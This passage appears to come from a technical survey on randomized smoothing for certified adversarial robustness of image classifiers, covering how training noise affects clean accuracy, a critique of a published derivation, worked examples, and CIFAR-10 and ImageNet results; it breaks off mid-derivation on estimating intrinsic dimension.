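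The number of clearly different points on a manifold grows exponentially with its dimension $k$. If it grows tenfold with each dimension, 30 dimensions give $10^{30}$ rival points, and a separation of about 5.9 is sufficient. At the same growth rate, 3072 dimensions give a sufficient separation of 59.5, which is more than the distance between opposite corners of the cube of images. These separations are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a single flat boundary between evenly spread classes needs no separation. Still, they suggest that a curved manifold behaves more like a space of $k$ dimensions than one of $d$, as long as it doesn't fold back too closely on itself.

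Melamed and colleagues leave the case of curved manifolds as an open problem for networks trained without noise. Their proof relies on weight components that the data never affect, and a manifold that bends through every direction would leave no such components.

### Noise along the manifold

None of this reduces the harm from tangent noise. Suppose the classes form alternating stripes within the subspace, 0.1 wide for class 1 and 0.2 wide for class 0, with the data spread evenly over them. Noise of level 0.25 reaches across several stripes, so almost exactly a third of the noisy copies of any point land in class 1 stripes. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 0 everywhere and misclassifies all the class 1 data, which is a third of the total. This happens with or without training noise at that level, and for any $k$ and $d$.

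The subspace result reduces the problem to one of the same kind in $k$ dimensions instead of $d$, where only the noise within the subspace matters. Regions there can still shrink as in the ball construction, and training noise can still fill gaps as in Theorem 4.3. A low intrinsic dimension therefore can't settle on its own whether training noise lowers or raises clean accuracy.

### Concentrated data and robust classifiers

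Pal and colleagues use a broader notion than a manifold. A distribution in $d$ dimensions is *$(C,\epsilon,\delta)$-concentrated* if some set holds at least $1-\delta$ of its probability but has volume at most $Ce^{-d\epsilon}$. They scale all inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1, and call a classifier $(\epsilon,\delta)$-robust if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it gives the right label at every point within $\epsilon$ of an input. They prove (Theorem 2.1) that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be concentrated, with $C$ equal to the volume of the region $A$ that the classifier assigns to it.

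For the proof, note that at least one class must meet the robustness standard on a share $1-\delta$ of its own data. Those inputs all lie at least $\epsilon$ inside the edge of $A$. Call the set of such points $A^{-\epsilon}$. Adding a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each of them stays within $A$, and the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result on the volumes of sums of sets, then gives

$$\mathrm{Vol}(A^{-\epsilon})\le(1-\epsilon)^d\,\mathrm{Vol}(A)\le e^{-d\epsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

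At $d=3072$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, nearly all of the class must fit into less than one part in $10^{13}$ of the region's volume.

Data can occupy a tiny volume without lying near a low-dimensional manifold. In 3072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.99 has less than one part in $10^{13}$ of the volume of a ball of radius 1, so data spread evenly through the smaller ball count as concentrated even though they vary freely in all 3072 dimensions. The theorem supports the idea that images occupy a tiny volume, but it gives no evidence that they have the low intrinsic dimension the subspace argument needs.

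Concentration alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, since all the classes could concentrate on the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition to prove a partial converse. Each class $j$ must have a set $S_j$ holding at least $1-\delta$ of its data, with at most a share $\gamma$ of those data within $2\epsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Their Theorem 3.1 then gives an $(\epsilon,\delta+\gamma)$-robust classifier, which assigns to class $j$ the points within $\epsilon$ of $S_j$, except any that are equally near another class's set. The proof uses the separation but doesn't require the sets to have small volume. It shows only that such a classifier exists, not whether training on noise would find it. But because a robust classifier is also right on clean inputs, accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on such data.

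To compare this with the impossibility results, Pal and colleagues examine one for data on a sphere. It gives a lower bound on the chance that an attack of size $\epsilon$ succeeds against the rarer class, and the bound weakens as that class's peak density rises. They construct a class concentrated so sharply around one point that its peak density is infinite, which makes the bound vacuous, and a flat boundary separates this class from the other. The resulting robustness is modest, since the class extends 0.1 from its centre and an attack of size 0.05 still succeeds on half of it, but that share no longer grows with the dimension.

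Their first result for subspaces covers two classes that lie in thin slabs around two perpendicular hyperplanes. For slabs of thickness $t$, some classifier has error at most $t/2+2\epsilon$ under attacks of size $\epsilon$, and its errors come from the region where the slabs cross. This bound doesn't depend on the dimension $d$ either, even though the hyperplanes, with $d-1$ dimensions each, are not low-dimensional.

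Pal and colleagues then allow each class its own low-dimensional subspace and build a classifier that uses no random noise. It reconstructs an input as a combination of training points, with a penalty that keeps the combination small, and takes a majority vote among the labels of the points that the solution selects. Theorem 4.1 of their paper proves that the same points are selected for every input in a certain polyhedron, so the label is certified throughout it. The polyhedron can contain perturbations much larger than a smoothing certificate allows. The theorem requires clean training points that lie exactly on the subspaces, and they acknowledge that real datasets might not have this structure.

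In the same model, if each of ten classes lies in its own 30-dimensional subspace, the data together span at most 300 dimensions. By the cancellation above, a perfect learner trained on Gaussian noise then ignores the noise in at least 2772 of the 3072 directions, even if the subspaces cross.

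## Whether the space between data points should count as a class

The subspace calculation depends on the exact formula for what a perfect learner learns from noisy data. Pal and Sulam's theorems instead use the plain convolution $h*\varphi_\alpha$, and in their examples $h$ is 0 wherever there are no data, so empty space counts as class 0. Several of their conclusions about noise training change without that assumption.

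### The step that fails

In Appendix B, Pal and Sulam calculate the probability of class 1 at a noisy point $z=X+V$ by splitting it according to the noise $v$. The correct split is

$$\mathbb{P}[Y=1\mid X+V=z]=\int \mathbb{P}[Y=1\mid X+V=z,\,V=v]\;p(v\mid X+V=z)\,dv .$$

The appendix uses $\varphi_\alpha(v)$ in place of the last factor, which treats the noise as independent of the noisy point. It cites the independence of $V$ and $X$, but that justifies only a later step, where the label does not depend further on $v$ once $X=z-v$ is given.

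In the simplest counterexample, all the data is at 0 and belongs to class 1. A noisy point at $z$ must then have noise $z$, and its label is certainly 1. The plain convolution instead averages $h$ over points around $z$ where no input occurs, so the result depends on values of $h$ that the data can't determine.

Statisticians have separate names for the two kinds of noise. *Measurement error and deconvolution in spaces of generalized functions* (2010) calls an error classical if it is independent of the true value, and Berkson if it is independent of the observed value. *Kernel Density Estimation with Berkson Error* (2014) describes a Berkson problem: estimating children's exposure to nitrogen dioxide from known concentrations in their kitchens and bedrooms. Each child's exposure varies around the recorded figure.

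*Identification and well-posedness in nonparametric models with independence conditions* (2012) gives the equations for classical and Berkson error. With classical error, the data density multiplies the unknown function before the convolution, while with Berkson error the convolution applies to the function alone. Noise-augmented training adds noise to a clean image and trains on only the noisy result, so its error is classical, but Appendix B uses the Berkson formula.

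The vote at prediction time adds independent noise to a known input, so the noise is Berkson error. Pal and Sulam's formula for the vote is therefore correct, and only their formula for training needs the density.

There seems to be no published correction of the derivation or reply to it. In their later paper with Vidal, Pal and colleagues treat empty space differently, with a robust classifier that extends each class's label a short way into it.

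### The gap example again

In Pal and Sulam's one-dimensional example, the data run from −0.25 to 0.25, and class 0 occupies only the gap between −0.02 and 0.02. At a smoothing width of $\beta=0.93$, noisy copies of the data extend to ±0.715.

We now train at the matched level, $\alpha=0.93$, and apply the exact formula. Every noisy training point between −0.715 and 0.715 is much more likely to have come from class 1 than from the gap, so the base classifier returns class 1 throughout that interval. All the noisy samples used in the vote fall inside the interval, so class 1 wins unanimously at every data point, and the only errors are the 8% of the data in the gap. The plain convolution gave 92% for the same noise levels.

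A classifier trained without noise can do equally well. Suppose it labels the data perfectly and extends the label at the data's edge outwards, so that it returns class 1 everywhere except in the gap. At most $0.04/0.93=4.3\%$ of the votes then come from the gap, and the error is again 8%. If it returns class 0 outside the data instead, the error is 92%. Both classifiers have zero error before the vote, so the clean data gives no reason to prefer either. The published gain of 84 points therefore depends on which class the classifier trained without noise assigns to space that contains no data.

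The table compares four treatments of the space beyond ±0.25, all at $\beta=0.93$. The last three rows are new calculations that don't appear in Pal and Sulam's paper.

| Space beyond ±0.25 | No training noise | α = 0.1 | α = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolution, empty space counted as class 0 | 92% | 8% | 92% |
| Exact formula, class 0 only where no training point can land | 92% | 8% | 8% |
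| Exact formula, edge label extended outwards | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Exact formula, real class 0 data out to ±0.75 | 31% | 3% | 31% |

In the second row, training noise helps mostly by extending the class 1 label past the ends of the data. Noise of width 0.06 is too narrow to fill the gap, but it extends class 1 to ±0.28 and reduces the error from 92% to 12%. Gaussian training noise reaches everywhere, so any positive level of it would extend the label indefinitely.

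The last row is the best case for Pal and Sulam's argument. Here the outer space contains real class 0 data, as dense as the rest. Without training noise, the vote returns class 0 everywhere and misclassifies all of class 1, which is now 31% of the data. Training at $\alpha=0.1$ fills the gap with class 1, while the real data keep the outer boundaries at ±0.25. The vote then returns class 1 between those boundaries and class 0 outside, so the only errors are in the gap.

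Theorem 4.3 is right that training noise can reduce clean error, and it can do so by filling a narrow gap. This version is better than the published one in one respect, because the vote separates the two classes instead of returning the majority class everywhere. It also confirms that the matched noise level needn't be the best, since at $\alpha=0.93$ the noise mixes the outer class 0 data with class 1 and the benefit disappears.

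### What survives of the other two theorems

The ball construction in Theorem 4.1, in which training noise can only do harm, holds if the data are evenly spread and extend well past every ball. Pal and Sulam's proof assumes only that the density is positive everywhere, which is not enough. For example, suppose the data run from −1.2 to 1.2, with class 1 between −0.2 and 0.2, class 0 elsewhere, and class 1 ten times as dense as class 0. Class 1 is then a single one-dimensional ball, so no other positive region can interfere. Both noise distributions are uniform from −0.5 to 0.5.

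Without training noise, class 1 gets at most 40% of the votes anywhere, so the smoothed classifier misclassifies all the class 1 data, which make up 67% of the total. With training noise, the dense class 1 data outweigh their neighbours and the boundaries move out to ±0.61, where they stay after the vote. The smoothed classifier then misclassifies only the class 0 data between 0.2 and 0.61 on either side of 0, and the error falls to 14%. This reverses the theorem's conclusion, even though the data density is positive everywhere.

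Pal and Sulam's simulation with random discs has a similar weakness near the edges of its square. At the largest training noise they plot, a radius of 20 in a square of side 100, noise added to points in 64% of the square's area can cross an edge. If the calculation counts the outside as class 0, as it does in the gap example, a good part of each curve depends on labels assigned to a region with no data.

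The general upper bound, Theorem 4.2, subtracts a training radius $r_\alpha$ from each region. Its derivation also fails for uneven data, as the earlier example with two clusters showed. A flat boundary isolates the faulty step. Let the noise be uniform on $[-a,a]$ with certain labels, so that $r_\alpha=0.5a$, and take a point $0.6a$ inside a class 1 region whose density is a tenth of its neighbour's. According to the theorem, training noise can't change the answer there. But the noise reaches $1.6a$ of class 1 at density 1 and $0.4a$ of class 0 at density 10, so the exact probability of class 1 is

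$$\frac{1.6}{1.6+4}=29\%,$$

and the base classifier returns class 0. It does so up to $0.82a$ inside the region.

A larger radius repairs the step if the density doesn't vary too much. Around a point in a confident part of a class 1 region, draw a ball that stays inside that part, and let $q$ be the share of the noise that falls within it. Let $\rho$ be the highest density outside the ball divided by the lowest density inside it. The exact probability of class 1 is then at least

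$$(0.5+\tau)\,\frac{q}{q+\rho(1-q)},$$

which is at least one half when $q\ge\rho/(\rho+2\tau)$. With $\rho=1$ this is Pal and Sulam's condition. The same argument works for class 0.

In 3072 dimensions, the repair requires only a slightly larger radius when $\rho$ is moderate. If $\alpha=0.25$ and the labels are certain, the radius rises from 13.9 at $\rho=1$ to 14.1 at $\rho=10$, because the noise nearly always has about the same length. But for data on a low-dimensional manifold, the lowest density inside any such ball is zero, so $\rho$ is infinite and no radius is large enough for Gaussian noise.

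### Three clusters on a line

Training on noise can still lower clean accuracy after the artificial class 0 is removed from empty space. In one example, a third of the data lies at each of −1, 0 and 1, with labels 0, 1 and 0, and the noise is Gaussian. The figures that follow come directly from the exact formula, and no published source gives them.

A perfect learner trained on noisy copies returns class 1 at $z$ if the middle cluster explains $z$ at least as well as the two outer clusters combined:

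$$e^{-z^2/2\alpha^2}\ \ge\ e^{-(z-1)^2/2\alpha^2}+e^{-(z+1)^2/2\alpha^2}.$$

Dividing by the left side turns this into $2\,e^{-1/2\alpha^2}\cosh(z/\alpha^2)\le1$. Class 1 therefore occupies the interval from $-b$ to $b$, where

$$b=\alpha^2\,\mathrm{arcosh}\!\left(\tfrac12 e^{1/2\alpha^2}\right).$$

For small $\alpha$, $b$ is practically 0.5, halfway to the neighbouring clusters. It shrinks as $\alpha$ grows and reaches zero at $\alpha=0.85$, where the two outer clusters together outweigh the middle one even at its centre, 0.

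The vote classifies the middle cluster correctly if at least half of its noisy copies land between $-b$ and $b$, which requires $b\ge0.674\beta$. When $\alpha=\beta=\sigma$, this condition fails once $\sigma$ passes about 0.66. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained without noise has its boundaries at ±0.5 and classifies the middle cluster correctly up to $\beta=0.74$. For noise levels between about 0.66 and 0.74, matched training therefore misclassifies a third of the data, while the nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors.

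At $\beta=0.7$, the result depends on the training noise as follows.

| Training noise α | Half-width b of class 1 | Votes for class 1 at the middle cluster | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nearest neighbour) | 0.500 | 52.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 52.1% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.475 | 50.3% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.418 | 45.0% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.273 | 30.3% | 33% |

As in the one-dimensional example from Mohapatra and colleagues, matched training beats the nearest-neighbour rule only on noisy inputs, and only slightly. At $\alpha=\beta=0.7$ it misclassifies 30.4% of them, against 30.6% for the nearest-neighbour rule, but its clean accuracy is 33 points lower.

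The nearest-neighbour rule is a favourable choice, because clean data don't determine where the boundaries between clusters go. A classifier with boundaries at ±0.2 would also make no errors before the vote, but the vote would misclassify the middle cluster at any $\beta$ above 0.30. The example shows that noise training can do worse than a classifier that labels empty space sensibly, but not that training without noise will produce such a classifier.

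Changing only the size of the middle cluster reverses the comparison. If it is twice as large as each outer cluster, the two classes are equally common. The nearest-neighbour rule doesn't depend on cluster size, and with both noise levels at 0.8, the correct class gets only 47% of the vote at the middle cluster, for an error of 50%. Noise training moves the boundaries from ±0.5 to ±0.91, which makes the vote correct at all three clusters. This advantage lasts until $\sigma$ reaches about 0.95, when the vote starts to misclassify the outer clusters instead. The plain convolution can't distinguish these two cases, because for a given labelling of the line it produces the same base classifier whatever the cluster sizes.

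With only two clusters of equal size, at −1 and 1 and in different classes, training on noise doesn't reduce clean accuracy at any noise level. The perfect learner's boundary is at 0 by symmetry, so more than half of the noisy copies of each cluster land on the correct side. Even at $\sigma=10$ the correct class gets 54% of the votes, although the certified radius is still only 1. This holds at every noise level only if the clusters are equal in size. If one is nine times as large as the other, the boundary moves past the smaller cluster once $\sigma$ exceeds 0.95, and the smoothed classifier misclassifies all of it.

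All these figures stay the same if the clusters lie on a line inside a space of 3072 dimensions, since noise perpendicular to the line affects neither the noise-trained classifier nor the nearest-neighbour rule. Training on noise lowers clean accuracy in the three-cluster example because other classes lie on both sides of a cluster, within reach of the noise.

### The uniform prior behind plain averaging

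Arce and colleagues recover randomized smoothing from their Bayesian defence against corrupted inputs only if the prior over clean inputs is uniform. For images, a uniform prior means that an array of random static is as likely to be a clean input as a photograph is. One of their own examples shows how much the prior matters. Let a clean value be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and let the corruption add independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_\delta^2$. Given a corrupted value $x'$, the expected clean value is $\lambda x'$ with

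$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\delta^2}.$$

A uniform prior corresponds to an infinite $\sigma_x$, so $\lambda=1$ and the best guess is the corrupted value itself. Suppose the noise level and the corrupted value are both 0.25. If clean values have a standard deviation of 1, the expected clean value is 0.24, and the uniform prior is a good approximation. If their standard deviation is 0.05, the expected clean value is 0.01, because nearly all of the observed deviation is noise. Clean data also varies little in directions normal to a data manifold, so the uniform prior is a poor approximation there.

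This does not undermine the certificate, which holds for any base classifier and requires no prior. It also does not make the vote a mistake, since the vote needn't be an attempt to infer the clean input. The averages also differ slightly, because Arce and colleagues average the model's probabilities while the standard vote counts its hard decisions. Their result does bear on describing noise-trained classifiers as a plain convolution, a description that also requires evenly spread data.

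They also tested two defences that replace the uniform prior with the training images. Each defence averages the model's predictions on these images, weighting each prediction by how likely the corruption is to turn that image into the observed input. On MNIST, the defences had clean accuracies of 87% and 89%, compared with 96% for the undefended model. Under a 50-step attack of size 2, their accuracies were 77% and 81%, compared with 6% for the undefended model.

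Arce and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to oversmoothing and link it to randomized smoothing. That link relies on the uniform prior, which these two defences don't use. A simpler explanation is that the defences apply the model only to training images that resemble the test image, never to the test image, and a finite training set only crudely approximates the true density of handwritten digits.

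## What experiments show about the loss and the best training noise

The worked examples so far assume a perfect learner and very simple data. Neither assumption holds for networks trained on photographs, so their accuracy loss has to be measured. In experiments, smoothing a network trained without noise consistently ruins its accuracy, and training with noise recovers most of the loss but not all of it. The best level of training noise is less clear from these experiments.

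### Training with and without noise

In 2026, Lin and colleagues compared the two directly. They used a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They smoothed the networks at $\beta=0.5$ with 100,000 votes per image. The table gives the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value.

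| Certified radius | CIFAR-10, no noise in training | CIFAR-10, noise in training | ImageNet, no noise in training | ImageNet, noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 63.4% | 0.4% | 56.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 41.4% | 0.2% | 45.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 21.8% | 0.0% | 34.6% |

Training on noise raises certified accuracy at radius zero by 55 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 56 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 accuracy without noise training, 8.4%, is below the 10% expected from guessing because the certification procedure's abstentions count as errors.

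For the same reason, accuracy at radius zero slightly understates clean accuracy. On ImageNet at $\sigma=0.25$, Cohen and colleagues measured 67% accuracy at radius zero with the certification procedure. A simpler procedure, which only requires the winning class to be clearly ahead of the runner-up, gave 69% with 10,000 votes and 65% with 100. With 100 votes, it abstained on 12% of images, most of which the smoothed classifier would have got wrong anyway.

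Accuracy also collapses without noise training when the votes are counted or certified differently. Lin and colleagues tested five other variants of smoothing. Without noise training, these scored between 7% and 13% on CIFAR-10 and at most 4.2% on ImageNet. The collapse also occurs with uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise. In a method that Yang and colleagues published in 2020, which used uniform noise and measured the radius as the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 was 10.2% without noise training and 69.8% with it. The network trained without noise still scored 9.1% at a radius of 3.0. A classifier that gives almost every noisy image the same class would produce about this result, since it is right on a tenth of the images and its predictions are very hard to change.

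Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, appears to remove the need for noise training. They report 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius zero and 75.2% at radius 1.0 with a network trained on clean images. But the method runs the network only once, on the clean image. It assumes that the network's internal features respond linearly to noise and derives an approximate distribution of outputs. It then draws its 100,000 samples from that distribution instead of taking a vote over noisy copies of the image.

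The confidence bound therefore covers errors in sampling from the approximation, but not the difference between the approximation and the network. That difference must be large here. The linear formula is meant for small noise, while noise at $\sigma=0.5$ has a length of about 27.7. When a network trained this way classifies noisy copies and the majority vote is taken, accuracy is 8.4%. The certificate from 2019 requires the network's real vote shares, so the 85.4% figure doesn't show that a smoothed classifier can do without noise training.

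### How accuracy falls as the noise increases

Cohen and colleagues made the standard measurements of the remaining loss in 2019. They tested a 110-layer residual network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a 50-layer one on 500 ImageNet images, with 100,000 votes per image.

| Noise level σ | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 0 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 |
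|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 0.25 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 57% | 46% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 44% | 38% |

Residual networks of this depth normally classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when trained and tested without noise. The total loss in accuracy is therefore at least 7 points at $\sigma=0.12$ and more than 40 at $\sigma=1.00$. Each doubling of the noise lowers accuracy by more than the one before, first by 6 points, then 11, then 19. The choice of test images alone gives the CIFAR-10 figures a margin of error of about 1 point and the ImageNet figures about 4.

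Plain noise training has not visibly improved since 2019. At $\sigma=0.50$, the 2019 results were 66% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on ImageNet, and the 2026 results were 63.4% and 56.5%, even though the newer ImageNet network was a transformer. Methods that go beyond plain noise training have done better at this noise level. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, an ensemble of several noise-trained networks reached 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 61.2% on ImageNet. UCAN, a 2025 method, reached 83.3% and 65.3%, but it adds different amounts of noise to different pixels, so its $\sigma$ of 0.5 doesn't describe the same noise.

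The same $\sigma$ disturbs a larger image less. Cohen and colleagues note that averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise level. They prove that a classifier for small images can be turned into one for images twice as wide and high that gives the same answers under twice the noise, with twice the certified radius. An ImageNet picture is usually 224 pixels wide. If a classifier averaged it down to the 32 pixels of CIFAR-10, noise of 1.00 would shrink to 0.14. The averaging would also destroy the detail needed to tell 1,000 classes apart, which helps explain why accuracy still drops to 44%. Losses at the same $\sigma$ are therefore not comparable between datasets.

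The noise-trained results in both tables all use matched noise, $\alpha=\beta$, so the results can't show how much of the loss comes from training on noise and how much from the vote, or whether another $\alpha$ would have done better.

### Whether the best training noise equals the smoothing noise

Two groups varied the training noise $\alpha$ at a fixed smoothing level $\beta$. At $\beta=0.50$, Cohen and colleagues got their best certified accuracy with matched training noise ($\alpha=\beta$). Pal and Sulam measured clean error over a fine grid of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, at several values of $\beta$ in the same range. The lowest error always came at some $\alpha$ above zero, but not always at $\alpha=\beta$. They add that unmatched noise had also done better in three earlier papers.

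The results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. A correct answer needs only more votes than any other class, while a certified radius of 0.5 at $\beta=0.5$ needs 84% of the votes. Suppose one network gives the right class 90% of the votes on 66% of images, and a second gives it 55% on 70% of images. If both are wrong on the rest, the second has higher clean accuracy (70% against 66%), but its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is zero, against 66% for the first. Training that favours large majorities can easily have a different best $\alpha$ from training that favours small majorities on more images.

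Some disagreement could remain at radius zero, where certified accuracy is almost the same as clean accuracy, and Pal and Sulam's evidence isn't precise enough to settle it. They used 200 votes per image on 4,000 test images for CIFAR-10, and 100 votes per image on 10,000 test images for MNIST. (Their MNIST network has only two outputs, so they presumably sorted the ten digits into two groups.) With 200 votes, an image whose true split is 52 to 48 gets the wrong majority more than a quarter of the time.

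The number of images matters more for finding the best $\alpha$, because error changes slowly near its minimum. If two networks differ on 10% of the 4,000 images, with one right and the other wrong, the standard error of the difference in their error rates is 0.5 points. If error were truly half a point higher at $\alpha=0.4$ than at $\alpha=0.5$, chance could easily make 0.4 look better. Pal and Sulam also choose the best $\alpha$ on the same images they use to report its error, and they give no error bars. They say that the size of the MNIST test set keeps their curves stable across random starting weights, but a large test set reduces sampling error and can't remove real differences between training runs.

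Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, ran the reverse experiment. They trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 with training noise $\alpha=0.5$, then varied the smoothing noise $\beta$, using 1,000 votes per image. Lowering $\beta$ raised accuracy at small radii but reduced the maximum radius. They expect a fixed training level to work well with smoothing levels close to it. These results are useful to someone who already has a trained network, but they don't show which $\alpha$ is best for a required $\beta$, since accuracy tends to rise as $\beta$ falls simply because the images become less noisy.

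Another of their experiments suggests that an exact match isn't essential. They trained one network on many noise levels, drawing a new $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for every image in every batch. Under ordinary smoothing, this network had a better combination of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack than networks trained at a single level, especially at higher noise. They conclude that it could replace the separate networks trained at levels of 0.37 and above. But this network also receives a noise level as an extra input, so the mixture of training levels may not be the only reason it did better.

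Yang and colleagues varied the shape of the noise but kept its level fixed, so their experiments don't show whether training and voting should use the same amount of noise.

A decisive experiment would vary $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately, train several networks at each $\alpha$, and report clean and certified accuracy for the same networks. The computing time required probably explains why nobody seems to have done this at scale. Lin and colleagues needed 9.8 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 votes, or 27 hours for the full test set. Testing five networks at each of ten values of $\alpha$, with ten values of $\beta$ for each network, would take 500 times as long, or about a year and a half on one processor. Measuring only clean accuracy would take less than six days, because 1,000 votes per image would be enough.

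On present evidence, $\alpha=0$ is a very poor choice for image networks smoothed at commonly used noise levels, and $\alpha=\beta$ is a sensible default for certified accuracy. The best $\alpha$ for clean accuracy may well differ from $\beta$, as it does in the previous section's three-cluster example, but nobody has reliably measured how large the difference is or how much accuracy the best $\alpha$ would gain over $\alpha=\beta$.

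### Giving each input its own noise level

Changing $\alpha$ can't remove the trade-off that comes from $\beta$. In the 2019 results for CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is highest at $\sigma=0.12$, but no image can be certified at a radius of 0.5 with that much noise. Moving from $\sigma=0.25$ to $\sigma=0.50$ lowers accuracy at radius zero by 11 points but gives 22% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. The same noise level has to be used for every image, whether it is close to a boundary or far from one. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found that the level giving the largest certified radius varies widely among CIFAR-10 test images. An obvious response is to let $\beta$ depend on the input.

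The ordinary certificate assumes that nearby points use the same noise level, so it doesn't allow the level to vary from image to image. In high dimensions, even a small difference can make the certificate wrong. Suppose the noise level is 0.25 at an image $x$ and 0.26 at another image almost identical to it. With 3072 coordinates, noisy copies of $x$ land about 13.86 away from it, give or take 0.18, while noisy copies of its neighbour land about 14.41 away. Suppose also that the base classifier returns class A within 14.13 of $x$ and class B beyond that. Class A then gets about 94% of the votes at $x$, but class B gets about 94% at the neighbour. The usual formula would certify a radius of 0.39 at $x$, even though a practically invisible change to the image changes the predicted class.

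Súkeník and colleagues studied this problem in general in 2021. Sun and colleagues summarize the result as showing that Neyman–Pearson-style proofs don't allow the noise level to vary by a useful amount. Hase and colleagues add that the 2021 framework works poorly at larger noise levels.

A selector that chooses the noise level can also be attacked. Hase and colleagues train a second network to choose $\beta$ for each image, with a penalty for straying from a target level, because optimizing for accuracy alone would push the network towards very little noise. When an attacker could target only the classifier, choosing $\beta$ per image gave higher certified accuracy than the best fixed $\beta$ at each radius. When the attacker could also target the selector, this advantage disappeared, and the method did worse than ordinary smoothing at larger radii.

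The noise-level selector is defended by taking the median of its outputs on noisy copies of the image, which slightly lowers clean accuracy. The certified results are approximate, because only three of the noise levels that the selector might return under attack were checked.

Sun and colleagues solve the certification problem by keeping the noise level constant in a neighbourhood of each input. Their method smooths twice:

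1. A first smoothed classifier votes on which noise level to use, from a fixed list. Its certificate gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which the chosen level can't change.
2. A second smoothed classifier votes on the class, using that noise level. Its certificate gives a radius $R_c$ within which the class can't change if the noise level stays the same.

Both guarantees hold within the smaller of the two radii, $\min(R_\sigma,R_c)$. Every point inside $R_\sigma$ uses the same noise level $\beta$, so the ordinary 2019 certificate applies unchanged. That is enough to avoid the obstacle from 2021, although Sun and colleagues say they avoid it through a proof based on Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change.

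The method is weakest at inputs where the vote on the noise level is close. If the first classifier uses noise of 1.0 and its vote splits 60 to 40, $R_\sigma$ is only 0.25, however decisive the vote on the class. Splitting the allowed failure probability between two certificates has a much smaller effect. If the total is 0.1%, the largest radius that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify falls from $3.81\beta$ to $3.79\beta$.

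On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report that their method improves certified accuracy over earlier input-dependent methods by 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. On ImageNet the gains are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The CIFAR-10 gains are relative, so a 20% improvement on an accuracy of 40% would be 8 points. They also report that the method does well at both small and large radii, which no single noise level did, and that it takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. Both classifiers in the main experiments rely on a separate denoiser, so the results don't show how much clean accuracy input-dependent noise would restore to a network trained on noise without one.

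### What an average certified radius can hide

Many papers summarize a smoothed classifier by its *average certified radius*, the mean radius over all test images, with errors counted as zero. This equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Clean accuracy is the height of that curve at radius zero, so a classifier can lose a lot of clean accuracy and keep the same average radius by certifying more images at large radii.

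In the 2019 CIFAR-10 results from Cohen and colleagues, for example, the classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ gets 77% of images right and the one with $\sigma=1.00$ gets 47%, yet the average certified radius is about equal for the two or higher for $\sigma=1.00$. This average is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Joining the published points with straight lines gives an area of at most 0.44 at $\sigma=0.25$. At $\sigma=1.00$ the area is 0.43 up to a radius of 1.5, and larger radii add more.

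A classifier that ignores its input can have a high average certified radius. If a base classifier always returns "cat", all votes agree, and with 100,000 votes each certified radius is $3.81\beta$. On ten equally common classes it is right 10% of the time, so its average certified radius is $0.38\beta$, which grows without limit as $\beta$ increases. At $\beta=1.5$ the average is 0.57, higher than the peak of 0.51 that Mohapatra and colleagues measured for real CIFAR-10 classifiers.

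Average certified radius can also reward making an easy image safer more than correcting a mistake. Raising the right class from 99% to 99.9% of the votes on an easy image adds $0.76\beta$ to that image's radius, about three times the $0.25\beta$ gained by turning an error into a correct answer with 60% of the votes. Some training methods, such as MACER from 2020, are designed to increase certified radii directly, so a higher average from such a method is not evidence that it preserved clean accuracy.

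Maximizing each image's radius separately is safer. Sun and colleagues train their first classifier to pick the noise level that gives each training image its largest certified radius. If wrong answers count as a radius of zero, meeting this target never requires giving up a correct answer on one image for a larger radius on another.

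## Whether real images lie near a low-dimensional manifold, and how far apart their classes are

According to the subspace argument, the clean accuracy lost to noise depends on the intrinsic dimension $k$ of the data, not on the number of pixels. For this to help with photographs, $k$ must be small and the classes must be far apart compared with the tangent noise. Published estimates of $k$ for the same image set differ by a factor of ten or more. Researchers have studied the distance between classes less, and the best-known measurements use a norm that converts poorly to Euclidean distance.

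### Dimension from the distances between neighbours

Doubling the radius around a data point doubles the number of neighbours within it if the data lie on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by $2^k$ in $k$ dimensions. The most common estimator reads $k$ from this growth. Suppose the data are evenly spread around a point $x$, and let $T_j$ be the distance to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. Look at the first $m$ neighbours and take the distance to the farthest, $T_m$, as given. Each of the other $m-1$ lies within a fraction $u$ of that distance with probability $u^k$, which gives a density of $ku^{k-1}$. The log-likelihood of $k$ is therefore

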